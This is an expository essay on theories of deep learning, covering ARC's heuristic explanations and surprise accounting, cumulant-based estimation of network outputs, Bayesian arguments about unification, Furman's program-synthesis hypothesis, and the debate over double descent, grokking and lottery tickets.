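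The main obstacle is the part of the network that seems to have no structure. A proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose 100 unexplained components each shift the score of an answer by 0.01, up or down. If the directions are unrelated, the shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1. In the worst case they all point the same way and add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof cannot rule one out. Gross and colleagues found that, even in a network with only one layer, such worst cases grow quickly as components feed into one another, until the bound is vacuous.

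### Heuristic explanations and surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to verify that AI systems won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, supported this work but doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. Proving that something lacks structure is often very hard. Mathematicians believe that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros because they see no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others, yet nobody has proved it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* therefore proposes heuristic explanations, in which one assumes a lack of structure by default, makes a best guess from the structure pointed out so far, and can revise the guess when someone points out more.

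In the example of the 100 components, a heuristic explanation would estimate the total shift at about 0.1 instead of assuming the worst case of 1. ARC wrote such an explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But a heuristic explanation gives no guarantee. If the 100 components all pushed the same way, the estimate would be wrong until someone noticed and revised it.

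To compare heuristic explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

ARC measures both terms in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin flip carries one bit and a certain outcome carries none. The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is given the explanation.

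ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves with seven gates each, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin flip landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of its four inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of 0.415 bits, so about 106 bits of surprise remain across all 256 inputs.

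The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Wherever an input enters one half directly, it enters the other half through a NOT, and in later layers the NOTs of the two halves match. This pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to specify. It makes the outputs of the two halves tend to differ, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. In addition, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, which covers seven pairs of gates and takes seven bits to specify. Together, the patterns make one half the negation of the other, since "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". A statement or its negation is always true, so the output is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

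| Structure pointed out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs is essential to the full explanation, but adding it to the first explanation lowers the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, because the pattern takes 15 bits and saves barely more than that. This could be a problem for ARC's long-term plan to search for explanations by gradually lowering the total surprise, since in this example a search would have little to guide it toward the pattern.

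Under surprise accounting, a table of memorized answers is a good enough explanation of a network if no other explanation has a lower total in bits. For addition modulo 113, the table has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits. The trigonometric account is the better explanation if it takes fewer bits than that, including the bits for every coincidence in the weights that it relies on.

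The formula resembles the standard compression test, but an explanation in ARC's sense has to start from the circuit's actual gates. The shortest model of the circuit's behaviour is a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE, which doesn't explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. The totals depend on a choice of default, such as treating AND and OR as equally likely. That choice is easy for a toy circuit and much harder for the weights of a trained network.

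### Estimating an average without running the network

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete test. Someone who understands a network's weights should be able to predict its average output at least as accurately as someone who spends the same amount of time running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this is always possible. Under this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation that is at most a constant factor larger than the network and that lets a single general procedure match the accuracy of sampling.

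The procedure has to be mechanistic, a term ARC uses without a formal definition. Roughly, this means it can't rely on the assumption that a network behaves on unseen inputs as it did on the ones tested. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic procedure would count only the 100 known cases out of 1,048,576 possible inputs and put it at about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, sampling gives the right answer without explaining why, but a mechanistic procedure can give that answer only after someone has supplied the reason.

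A network's average output can sometimes be calculated from its weights instead of estimated from samples. Suppose two hidden units each receive an input z that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each applies max(0, z). The average of max(0, z) over that curve is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If the network's output is 3 times the first unit minus the second, its average is 3 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.80. If the two inputs are independent, an estimate from running the network on 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.18.

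In deeper layers, the inputs to a unit no longer follow an exact bell curve, and different units are correlated. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order, until it reaches the output. It uses the weights of one specific network and averages over inputs, whereas the infinite-width theories average over random draws of the weights.

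For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the algorithm needed about a thousandth as much computation as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and between a hundredth and a tenth as much when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which also governs the finite-width expansion of Roberts and colleagues.

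The advantage is largest for rare events. In one test, the algorithm estimated the probability that an output would exceed a certain threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, whereas that many samples would usually contain no such event. ARC cares about this case because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test.

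But these networks were untrained, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step. In a random network, the low-order cumulants carry most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need to be told which ones to track. The researchers measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations and did not optimize the code for speed, so even for random networks the algorithm often takes longer than sampling on actual hardware.

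Results on trained networks are more modest. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Of the three networks examined in the AlgZoo post, ARC fully understands the smallest but not the largest. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on estimating the probability of rare events in trained language models with one to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activations beat plain sampling, but the best methods still relied on running the model, using inputs chosen to make the rare event more likely.

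AIcrowd's public contest with ARC on the estimation task also starts with random networks, and AIcrowd calls trained ones "remarkably hard". In a personal account of the research, a member of ARC writes that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding and using structure. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Whether large networks have short explanations

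The networks that researchers have explained this well solve tasks with short solutions. A large language model may have no short explanation, because much of its ability may consist of facts about the world, as Lillicrap and Kording argued. If so, the trigonometric account of addition is a poor guide to what researchers will find in larger models.

ARC replies that an explanation doesn't have to be short. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a simple behaviour of GPT-3, a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile". An explanation with 175 billion parameters, as many as the model, would be far too large for a person to understand, but an algorithm could search for it while the model trains. *Competing with sampling* likewise allows an explanation to be as incomprehensible as the network, because an algorithm will read it.

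This reply answers the objection only by changing the aim. Lillicrap and Kording want an explanation that a person can understand as a whole, and one with 175 billion parameters is too large for that. It would still be more useful than the trivial explanation, which is to run the network step by step and see what it does on one input at a time. ARC's explanation would give averages and probabilities over inputs that nobody has tried, and that may be enough to predict rare failures.

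A network can also look more complicated than it is. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of variables. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In the paper, a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies when described in terms of such exponents, and turns out to be adding them. Mathematicians already knew about these exponents, but nobody has a comparable list of variables for English text.

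A stronger version of the objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no practical analysis of the finished network could explain it. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. ARC conjectures that building the explanation this way can take at most a constant factor longer than training the network. On this view, to explain what a network does, researchers may need to know how training produced its weights as well as the weights themselves.

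No one can deduce from a model's weights what inputs it will get. Someone has to measure, for example, how often people ask it for help with homework. The ARC researcher accepts such measurements because, he argues, training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. He would use samples to learn what the inputs are like and then deduce from the weights what the model does with them. He says ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

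## Whether explaining many different phenomena is evidence for a theory

An explanation of one trained network may not apply to any other, but a theory of deep learning has to cover many networks and many kinds of behaviour. Some researchers take wide coverage as evidence that a theory is true. They reason that a false theory might fit one observation by luck but probably wouldn't fit ten unrelated ones. This argument is attractive in a field with many surprising observations and few successful advance predictions. The strength of the evidence depends on how independent the observations are and how well rival theories explain them.

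### Consilience and unification

In 1847, the philosopher of science William Whewell described a demanding version of the criterion. A hypothesis that scientists adjusted to fit one class of facts must also fit a quite different class that they had not considered. Whewell called such a fit a consilience of inductions and wrote that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence". Explaining many facts does not meet his standard if the scientists had all of them in view when they built the hypothesis.

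Later philosophers connected breadth with understanding. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent phenomena we have to accept as given. Philip Kitcher proposed instead in 1981 that a theory unifies when scientists can derive many conclusions from it by reusing a few patterns of argument. He added that the patterns must be strict, because otherwise "God wanted it so" would unify everything. But a theory that unifies in either sense might only be more convenient than its rivals, so anyone who treats breadth as evidence also has to show that it makes the theory more likely to be true.

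*A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (Myrvold, 2003) shows this for one kind of unification, using the choice between Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy. Seen from Earth, Mars takes 1.88 years on average to go once around the sky, and about every 2.14 years it stops and moves backwards for a while. In a Sun-centred system, this happens when Earth overtakes Mars. Earth completes one lap a year and Mars completes 0.532 (1/1.88), so Earth gains 0.468 of a lap each year and overtakes Mars every 2.14 years. In the simplest Earth-centred system, Mars rides on a small circle whose centre travels around Earth. The small circle could turn at any speed, so the 2.14 years can't be calculated from the 1.88.

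Suppose each theory initially allows 100 equally likely values for each number. The Earth-centred theory gives the observed pair a probability of 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. The Sun-centred theory gives the pair a probability of one in 100, because the first number fixes the second. Neither number alone favours either theory, but together they favour the Sun-centred one by a factor of 100.

Let W(e) be the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the evidence e under theory T divided by its probability under a rival R. When these are the only two theories, Myrvold's result is

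W(e₁ and e₂) = W(e₁) + W(e₂) + I_T(e₁, e₂) − I_R(e₁, e₂)

Here I_T(e₁, e₂) = log₂[P(e₂ | e₁, T)/P(e₂ | T)] is the information that one piece of evidence gives about the other if T is true, and I_R is the same quantity for R. For Mars the formula gives 0 + 0 + 6.6 − 0 = 6.6 bits, which is again a factor of 100. The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so it doesn't require the assumption that nature is simple. Timothy McGrew published a similar account the same year, and *On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification* (Schupbach, 2005) traces both accounts to the same inequality.

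A theorist can add rules to a theory until it fits the data as well as its rival, but the resulting version starts out less probable. Ptolemy's actual system fitted the 2.14 years too, because he added a rule that tied the small circle's motion to the Sun's. If 100 such rules were equally plausible beforehand, the version with the right one starts with a hundredth of the probability of the Earth-centred theory as a whole. If the general Earth-centred and Sun-centred theories were equally probable at the start, Ptolemy's version is still 100 times less probable than the Sun-centred theory after fitting the data equally well.

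The kernel theory of lazy networks unifies phenomena in Myrvold's sense. In the theory, how fast a network learns a function during training and how well it learns that function from limited data depend on the same eigenvalues, though the two could have been unrelated. Suppose the error on one function shrinks ten times as fast as on another, so its eigenvalue is ten times larger. If the function learned faster has a learnability of 0.8, its eigenvalue is four times the threshold κ. The other function's eigenvalue is then 0.4κ, and its learnability must be 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

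Many explanations in deep learning offer only a common origin for different phenomena. For example, someone might attribute two phenomena to a preference for simple functions without being able to predict anything about one from the other. Myrvold (2016), in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, argues that a common origin does not by itself add support. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, reply that his view of evidence is too narrow and should include observations outside the theory's intended domain. Forster, in *Discussion*, accepts that Myrvold has captured an important feature of unified theories but thinks its value lies in predictive accuracy, not confirmation. This dispute makes little practical difference for the kernel theory, because someone can check its predicted learnability of 0.29.

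### How much each phenomenon adds

The same reasoning extends to any number of phenomena E₁ to Eₙ. Bayes' theorem gives

posterior odds = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

rᵢ = P(Eᵢ | T, E₁, …, Eᵢ₋₁) / P(Eᵢ | R, E₁, …, Eᵢ₋₁)

The odds are the probability of T divided by the probability of R, before and after taking the evidence into account. Each ratio rᵢ compares how probable a phenomenon is under T with how probable it is under R, given the phenomena already counted.

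Suppose a theory gives each of five phenomena a probability of 0.8 and its rival gives each a probability of 0.2, regardless of which others have been observed. Each observed phenomenon then multiplies the odds of the theory against the rival by 4, and all five multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. If the rival gives each phenomenon a probability of 0.7 instead, all five multiply the odds by only about 1.95. The theory explains the same five phenomena in both cases, so the number it explains doesn't by itself determine how strong the evidence is.

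Dependence between the phenomena has a similar effect. Suppose the first has a probability of 0.8 under the theory and 0.2 under the rival, and that, given the first, the other four are equally probable under both theories. The total factor is 4, because the last four ratios are all 1. Five observations that all reflect a network's bias toward simple functions may be dependent in this way, since a rival theory that includes that bias can explain all five.

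A theory's failures also count as evidence. Suppose we add a sixth phenomenon to the comparison with the rival that gives each of the five a probability of 0.7. If the theory gave the sixth a probability of 0.1 and the rival gave it 0.5, the total factor drops from 1.95 to 0.39, so the evidence now favours the rival. Supporters who list only the phenomena their theory explains leave out this part of the calculation.

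The odds don't depend on how someone divides the evidence. *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue* argues that logically equivalent theories, and logically equivalent bodies of evidence, should be equally unified, and objects that the leading measures of unification violate this, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure unification itself. For example, an astronomer who records the two facts about Mars as a single fact has nothing left to unify, but that single fact still favours the Sun-centred theory by 100 to 1. So researchers don't have to settle whether two similar observations about networks are one phenomenon or two, as long as they use the right conditional probabilities.

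Large odds in favour of a theory over one rival also don't make the theory probable. Suppose three theories start with equal probability, and two of them give each of the five phenomena a probability of 0.8 while the third gives 0.2. The third is practically eliminated, but the other two each end up at just under 50%. In deep learning, the equally good rival may be a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

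### Five lines of evidence for a future theory

Simon and colleagues argue from breadth in a different way. Their claim is that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they support it with five lines of research, each of which they compare to a tool of physics:

- Theorists can solve some simplified settings exactly, such as deep linear networks, much as physicists solve the hydrogen atom.
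- Limits such as infinite width make networks easier to analyse, as the limit of infinitely many particles does for gases.
- Simple empirical laws, including scaling laws and the edge of stability, describe large-scale behaviour, like the laws of Kepler and Ohm.
- Theories of hyperparameters, such as μP, separate the effects of an engineer's choices from the rest of training, much as physicists rescale an equation to remove its units.
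- Different models show common behaviours, including similar inductive biases and internal representations. The physical counterpart is that very different materials behave alike near a phase transition.

No single theory covers all five lines. The kernel formulas require fixed features, whereas the mean-field limit requires features that change during training, and nobody has derived most of the empirical laws. The list is therefore evidence that a unified theory is possible. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely these results would be if no such theory were ever found. Exactly solvable models seem likely either way. Economists have many of them, and empirical laws such as the one for city sizes, but still have no mechanics of the economy.

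The common behaviours are probably better evidence. If every network's success depended on its own architecture and data, it would be surprising for different networks to develop similar representations. Shared behaviour also allows a type of explanation that Thompson describes, in which a minimal model shows why the details don't matter. Her example is a class of nerve cells that differ greatly in their molecular make-up but turn input current into firing in the same way. Mathematicians can transform models of all these cells into one simple model, which explains the shared behaviour without describing any particular cell. The simple model explains one phenomenon in many different cells, whereas Myrvold's examples concern several phenomena under one theory.

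The comparison with physics is the kind of evidence that Castellani and colleagues want to admit, because the history of mechanics lies outside any theory of networks. How much it supports the claim depends on whether networks resemble the systems that physicists have managed to simplify. Lillicrap and Kording point out that trained units, unlike gas atoms, are not interchangeable, which is a reason to doubt the resemblance, at least for the trained weights.

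### Deep learning as a search for programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, a January 2026 LessWrong post by Zach Furman, proposes a single explanation for many phenomena. Furman complains that each discovery about networks seems to need its own theory. For example, he says the usual account of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows, has nothing in common with theories of how language models learn to copy repeated text. He writes, "One naturally worries that we are juggling epicycles", referring to the small circles of Earth-centred astronomy.

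Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which uses only a few inputs. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly. Furman suggests that gradient descent reaches similar solutions in a completely different way, with a practical amount of computation.

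Furman's direct evidence comes from inside trained networks. Besides the transformer that adds by rotating, he cites work on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers traced a unit that detects dog heads to earlier units that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also reuses its simpler detectors for many objects, as a programmer reuses a subroutine. He then applies the hypothesis to three broader puzzles.

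The first puzzle is how a network of practical size can represent its task. A general function of many inputs needs an astronomical number of parameters. A table giving the parity of 100 bits (whether the number of ones is odd) needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10³⁰, but a circuit can compute it with only 99 gates that each combine two bits. Mathematicians have shown that networks of modest size can represent any function that a circuit of modest size computes. They have also found functions, typically ones computed step by step, for which a deep network needs exponentially fewer parameters than a shallow one. If recognizing a cat is also a step-by-step computation, a network of practical size may be able to do it.

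The next puzzle is generalization. Furman explains the random-label experiments by saying that a short program fits the true labels, whereas only something like a look-up table fits the random ones. On this account, larger networks do better because they give the search more room to find the short program. The last puzzle is that networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, often converge on representations that a simple linear transformation can map onto one another. Furman suggests that they are all approaching the same small set of good programs.

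How far these successes favour the hypothesis depends on what rival theories predict. The kernel theory also accounts for the random-label experiments, since it treats random labels as noise. Theorists who assume that images lie near a low-dimensional surface also avoid the astronomical parameter count, without mentioning programs. Furman's explanations of random labels and of scale rely on the same preference for simplicity, so a rival theory with that preference would explain both. Convergence across architectures may be the strongest evidence of the three, because each architecture has its own kernel, so convergence is harder for the kernel theory to explain. But similar data could also produce similar representations without any programs, and Furman allows that some of the convergence may come from gradient descent rather than from the set of good solutions.

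Parity is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis. Parity has a very short program, so a search for the shortest program should find it quickly. In later comments, Furman points out that parity is easy for a Bayesian learner but hard for gradient descent. He therefore expects the full account to depend on learning dynamics, which determine which programs training can reach. That is a reasonable revision, but someone has to specify beforehand which programs are reachable. Otherwise supporters could decide which programs count as reachable after seeing which ones training found.

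Furman acknowledges two larger gaps. First, programs are discrete, but weights vary continuously. If an experimenter gradually changes the weights of a network that runs one program into those of a network that runs another, there is no obvious point at which the program changes. Furman says the hypothesis needs a mathematical definition of a space of programs, which doesn't exist yet. Second, he has no explanation of how gradient descent could favour short programs when the loss doesn't measure a program's length. Until theorists fill these gaps, they can only guess what probability the hypothesis gives to any of the phenomena.

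Most networks remain hard to read, and Furman considers whether this counts against his hypothesis. He imagines neuroscientists who probe a computer chip's transistors while it runs a video game. They would fail to find the program although the chip certainly runs one, so he concludes that failure to find programs in networks doesn't show that there are none. This makes the failures weaker evidence against the hypothesis, but supporters who count the readable networks in its favour must still count the others against it. Suppose the chance of finding a readable program in a given network is 30% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 3, and a failure multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the networks are independent tests, five failures more than cancel one success.

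### When rivals explain the same things

This problem came up in a LessWrong exchange about singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning that some researchers apply to neural networks. One commenter praised the theory for making deep learning less surprising. For example, it implies that the effective number of parameters can depend on the data, so the success of overparameterized networks is no longer puzzling. Another commenter replied that most potential theories of deep learning can explain these things, so they don't particularly distinguish this one.

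The theory's defender agreed that the example was not worth much by itself and said it was just easy to state briefly. The defender's other reasons were that the theory is older than deep learning, identifies where classical statistics went wrong, and quantitatively describes sudden transitions in some toy models. Other phenomena, including grokking, seemed to fit it intuitively, though the defender acknowledged that nobody had shown this rigorously.

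In terms of the formula, the critic is claiming that these phenomena have ratios close to 1. That is true against some rival theories but not all. The random-label results eliminated theories that explain generalization by the limited capacity of a network's architecture, because the results had a probability near zero under those theories. A phenomenon that every remaining theory explains may have ruled out others earlier, even if it can't help researchers choose among those that remain.

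The critic's claim that most theories can explain a given phenomenon also depends on what counts as an explanation. One theorist may derive an error curve while another tells a plausible story about it, and both may claim to have explained it. But if the story would fit many other curves equally well, it gives the observed curve a low probability, even though it sounds just as convincing. Some of the theories the critic counts as explaining the phenomenon therefore explain it poorly.

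Sometimes the rival is a more general version of the same theory. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* praises singular learning theory as a model of Bayesian learning but objects to how people interpret some experiments. Researchers find quantities that resemble those of thermodynamics, and others then take these findings as support for the specific mathematics of singular learning theory. Vaintrob thinks they support only a broader thermodynamic view of learning. If the broad view and the specific theory make the results equally likely, the results raise the probability of both but can't show that the specific mathematics is right.

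### Prime numbers and other explanations after the fact

Jeffares and van der Schaar also favour breadth, mainly because they expect broad theories to be more useful. They contrast "broad explanatory theories" with narrow ad hoc hypotheses, a term they base on Karl Popper's criticism of patches that make a theory fit an experiment again but have no testable consequences of their own. Their example of a broad theory is the classical trade-off between models that are too simple and models that are too flexible. It implies that once a growing model starts to do worse, making it larger won't help. Double descent contradicts this, so researchers who revise the trade-off to account for it learn something that could affect an engineer's decisions.

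Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a theory to illustrate the kind they oppose. They took published examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' parameters and counted how many were prime numbers. In both cases the count closely tracked test performance, though computing it did not require the test labels. They also made up a mechanism, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data make training favour prime weights. An engineer who believed the theory might try to control the number of prime parameters, which they call a dead end.

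If theories are judged only by how many phenomena they cover, the parody, which covers two, ranks above a careful derivation of double descent alone. The match also need not be a coincidence. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, so a change in the typical size of the weights could change the number of primes, and many other quantities that depend on the size of the weights might follow the same curves.

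The formula shows why the match is such weak evidence. Suppose a researcher can calculate 1,000 quantities from a network's weights, and each has a 1% chance of following both curves for no deep reason. About ten will, so a researcher who checks all 1,000 and publishes the best match is practically certain to find one, even if none of them explains anything. If the researcher had named a single quantity beforehand, the chance of such a match would have been only 1%.

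A theory can also be so flexible that fitting an observation is little evidence for it. Suppose test error could follow any of four patterns as a network grows, and a theory's supporters can get all four from it by adjusting an assumption. Without a reason to prefer one adjustment, the theory gives each pattern a probability of 0.25. Someone with no theory would do the same, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whichever pattern appears. A theory that gave one pattern a probability of 0.8 would have a ratio of 3.2 if that pattern appeared, but a different pattern could count heavily against it.

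The claim that networks prefer simple functions can become flexible in this way if nobody defines simplicity separately from training. If "simple" means whatever training tends to find, the claim is true of every possible learning method. Furman warns against a version of this mistake in singular learning theory, which is to define complexity as the quantity that learning reduces and then conclude that learning prefers simplicity. He also notes that a preference for simple functions explains good performance only if real tasks have simple solutions, so a theory needs a measure of simplicity that applies to tasks as well as networks.

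### Ways to make breadth count

A vague theory is less likely to fit numerical results. In the edge-of-stability experiments, the calculated threshold for the sharpness is 200, 380 or about 136, depending on the version of gradient descent. A rival theory that extends the observed rule for plain gradient descent would predict 200 for all three. Another rival, which treats every value from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely, gives a probability of 1% to any range of ten. If the theory gives a probability of 80% to the range containing the measurement, each such measurement favours it over this second rival by a factor of 80. These experiments therefore support the claim that the stability threshold determines the level at which the sharpness plateaus, although the calculation did not predict that there would be a plateau.

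The fit is more convincing when two kinds of measurement give the same value for a constant. Myrvold gives the example of Newton, who found the power of distance in the law of gravity in two ways. Kepler's third law, which compares different planets, gives −2. So does the fact that each planet's orbit keeps almost the same orientation, because a different power would make the orbit rotate. If a nearly circular orbit rotated by one degree per revolution, the power would be about −2.006. A scaling exponent can be tested in the same way, by comparing the value calculated from the data with the value measured on trained networks.

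The defender of singular learning theory cited the theory's age, which gives a different kind of protection, because nobody can have designed a theory to fit observations made after its publication. But there are many old theories, and people notice the ones that seem to fit. Someone also has to connect an old theory to a new observation, for example by deciding which of its quantities corresponds to test error, and they do this after seeing the data. Age therefore rules out fitting the original theorems to the data, but not fitting their application to networks. Myrvold's method of asking what a reasonable person who knew the theory but not the observation would have expected is a partial substitute, though it is hard to do honestly for people who already know the answer.

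Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and method before they run the experiment. This would have prevented a search through 1,000 quantities, and it makes failures public. But preregistration is a weaker safeguard in deep learning than in medicine, because many of these experiments take only a few hours on an ordinary computer, and a researcher could run one privately before registering the prediction. Double descent and grokking are also already known, so it is too late to preregister their discovery. Researchers can still register predictions for a new dataset or architecture, or let someone else choose the test conditions.

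They also ask researchers to compare competing explanations, and report that few papers on such phenomena do so. Making these comparisons is the most direct remedy, because the formula depends only on how the theories differ. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they tested more than 40 generalization measures on the same networks. To apply the method to the prime-number theory, researchers would vary depth, width and learning rate separately and check whether the count of primes still tracks test performance better than the overall size of the weights does.

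When two theories agree about most known phenomena, the most useful experiments are those for which they predict different results. Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If training resembles Bayesian learning over all possible weights, a large enough network should learn such a function fairly easily, because some settings of its weights contain the whole program. But gradient descent can't find it in a practical amount of time unless standard cryptography is broken. A theory based on Bayesian learning and one based on gradient descent can both explain why networks generalize on photographs, so more examples of that kind would do little to separate them.

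## Whether the phenomena are the right ones to explain

A theory can explain many phenomena and still miss what matters about deep networks if the phenomena are badly chosen. Much of the debate over this choice concerns double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis. Some critics say these rarely matter when engineers train real networks, and others point out that much simpler models show some of the same behaviour.

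### Double descent

According to textbooks, the error on new data first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit chance patterns in its training set. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended this curve beyond the point where the model fits its training data exactly. They fixed a network's first-layer weights at random values and fitted only the output weights to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. When several solutions fitted exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

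As the number of hidden features grew, the test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, one for each training example, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With still more features, the error fell again, to below its lowest value before the peak.

They found a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), because the network had to match ten outputs for each digit. To see the curve clearly, they had to initialize each network smaller than this with the trained weights of an even smaller one. Without this step the results varied much more, though the peak was still visible.

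Their explanation is that a larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, including smoother ones with smaller weights. When they fitted ten points on a line, the norm of the weights, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to divide modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network received every number as a separate symbol, with no information about size or order. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations and got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those equations right.

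The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the researchers trained on 25 to 30% of the table. In that range, each percentage point of data removed increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by between five and eight. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data rose closer together in time.

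Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. Without some regularization, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition only memorized the training data. But the million-step run used no weight decay, so an explanation that relies entirely on weight decay can't cover every case.

### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. If they train the smaller network from new random weights, however, it usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this:

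1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values, and repeat from step 2.

They applied this to a network with 266,000 weights that classified MNIST digits. With 21% of its weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out data) 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and its performance fell back to the full network's only when 3.6% were left.

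The starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections. When Frankle and Carbin kept the 21% pattern but drew new random weights, the network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate than with the original ones. They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets, and hypothesized that every large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller one that, trained alone from its original starting values, matches the full network's accuracy in at most as many training steps.

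"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" also proposes, but does not test, a stronger conjecture that training a full network works by finding and training such a subnetwork. Larger networks would then be easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. This conjecture, unlike the hypothesis itself, would help explain why overparameterized networks succeed. The experiments show that winning tickets exist, but a full network might still learn in some other way.

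### The edge-case objection

Jeffares and van der Schaar call all three phenomena edge cases, which challenge researchers' intuitions but are not prominent in practical applications. They report that the three original papers had a combined 7,272 citations by June 2025. At least one of the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket" appeared in 149 papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. Jeffares and van der Schaar think much of this research tries to solve puzzles that cause engineers no trouble.

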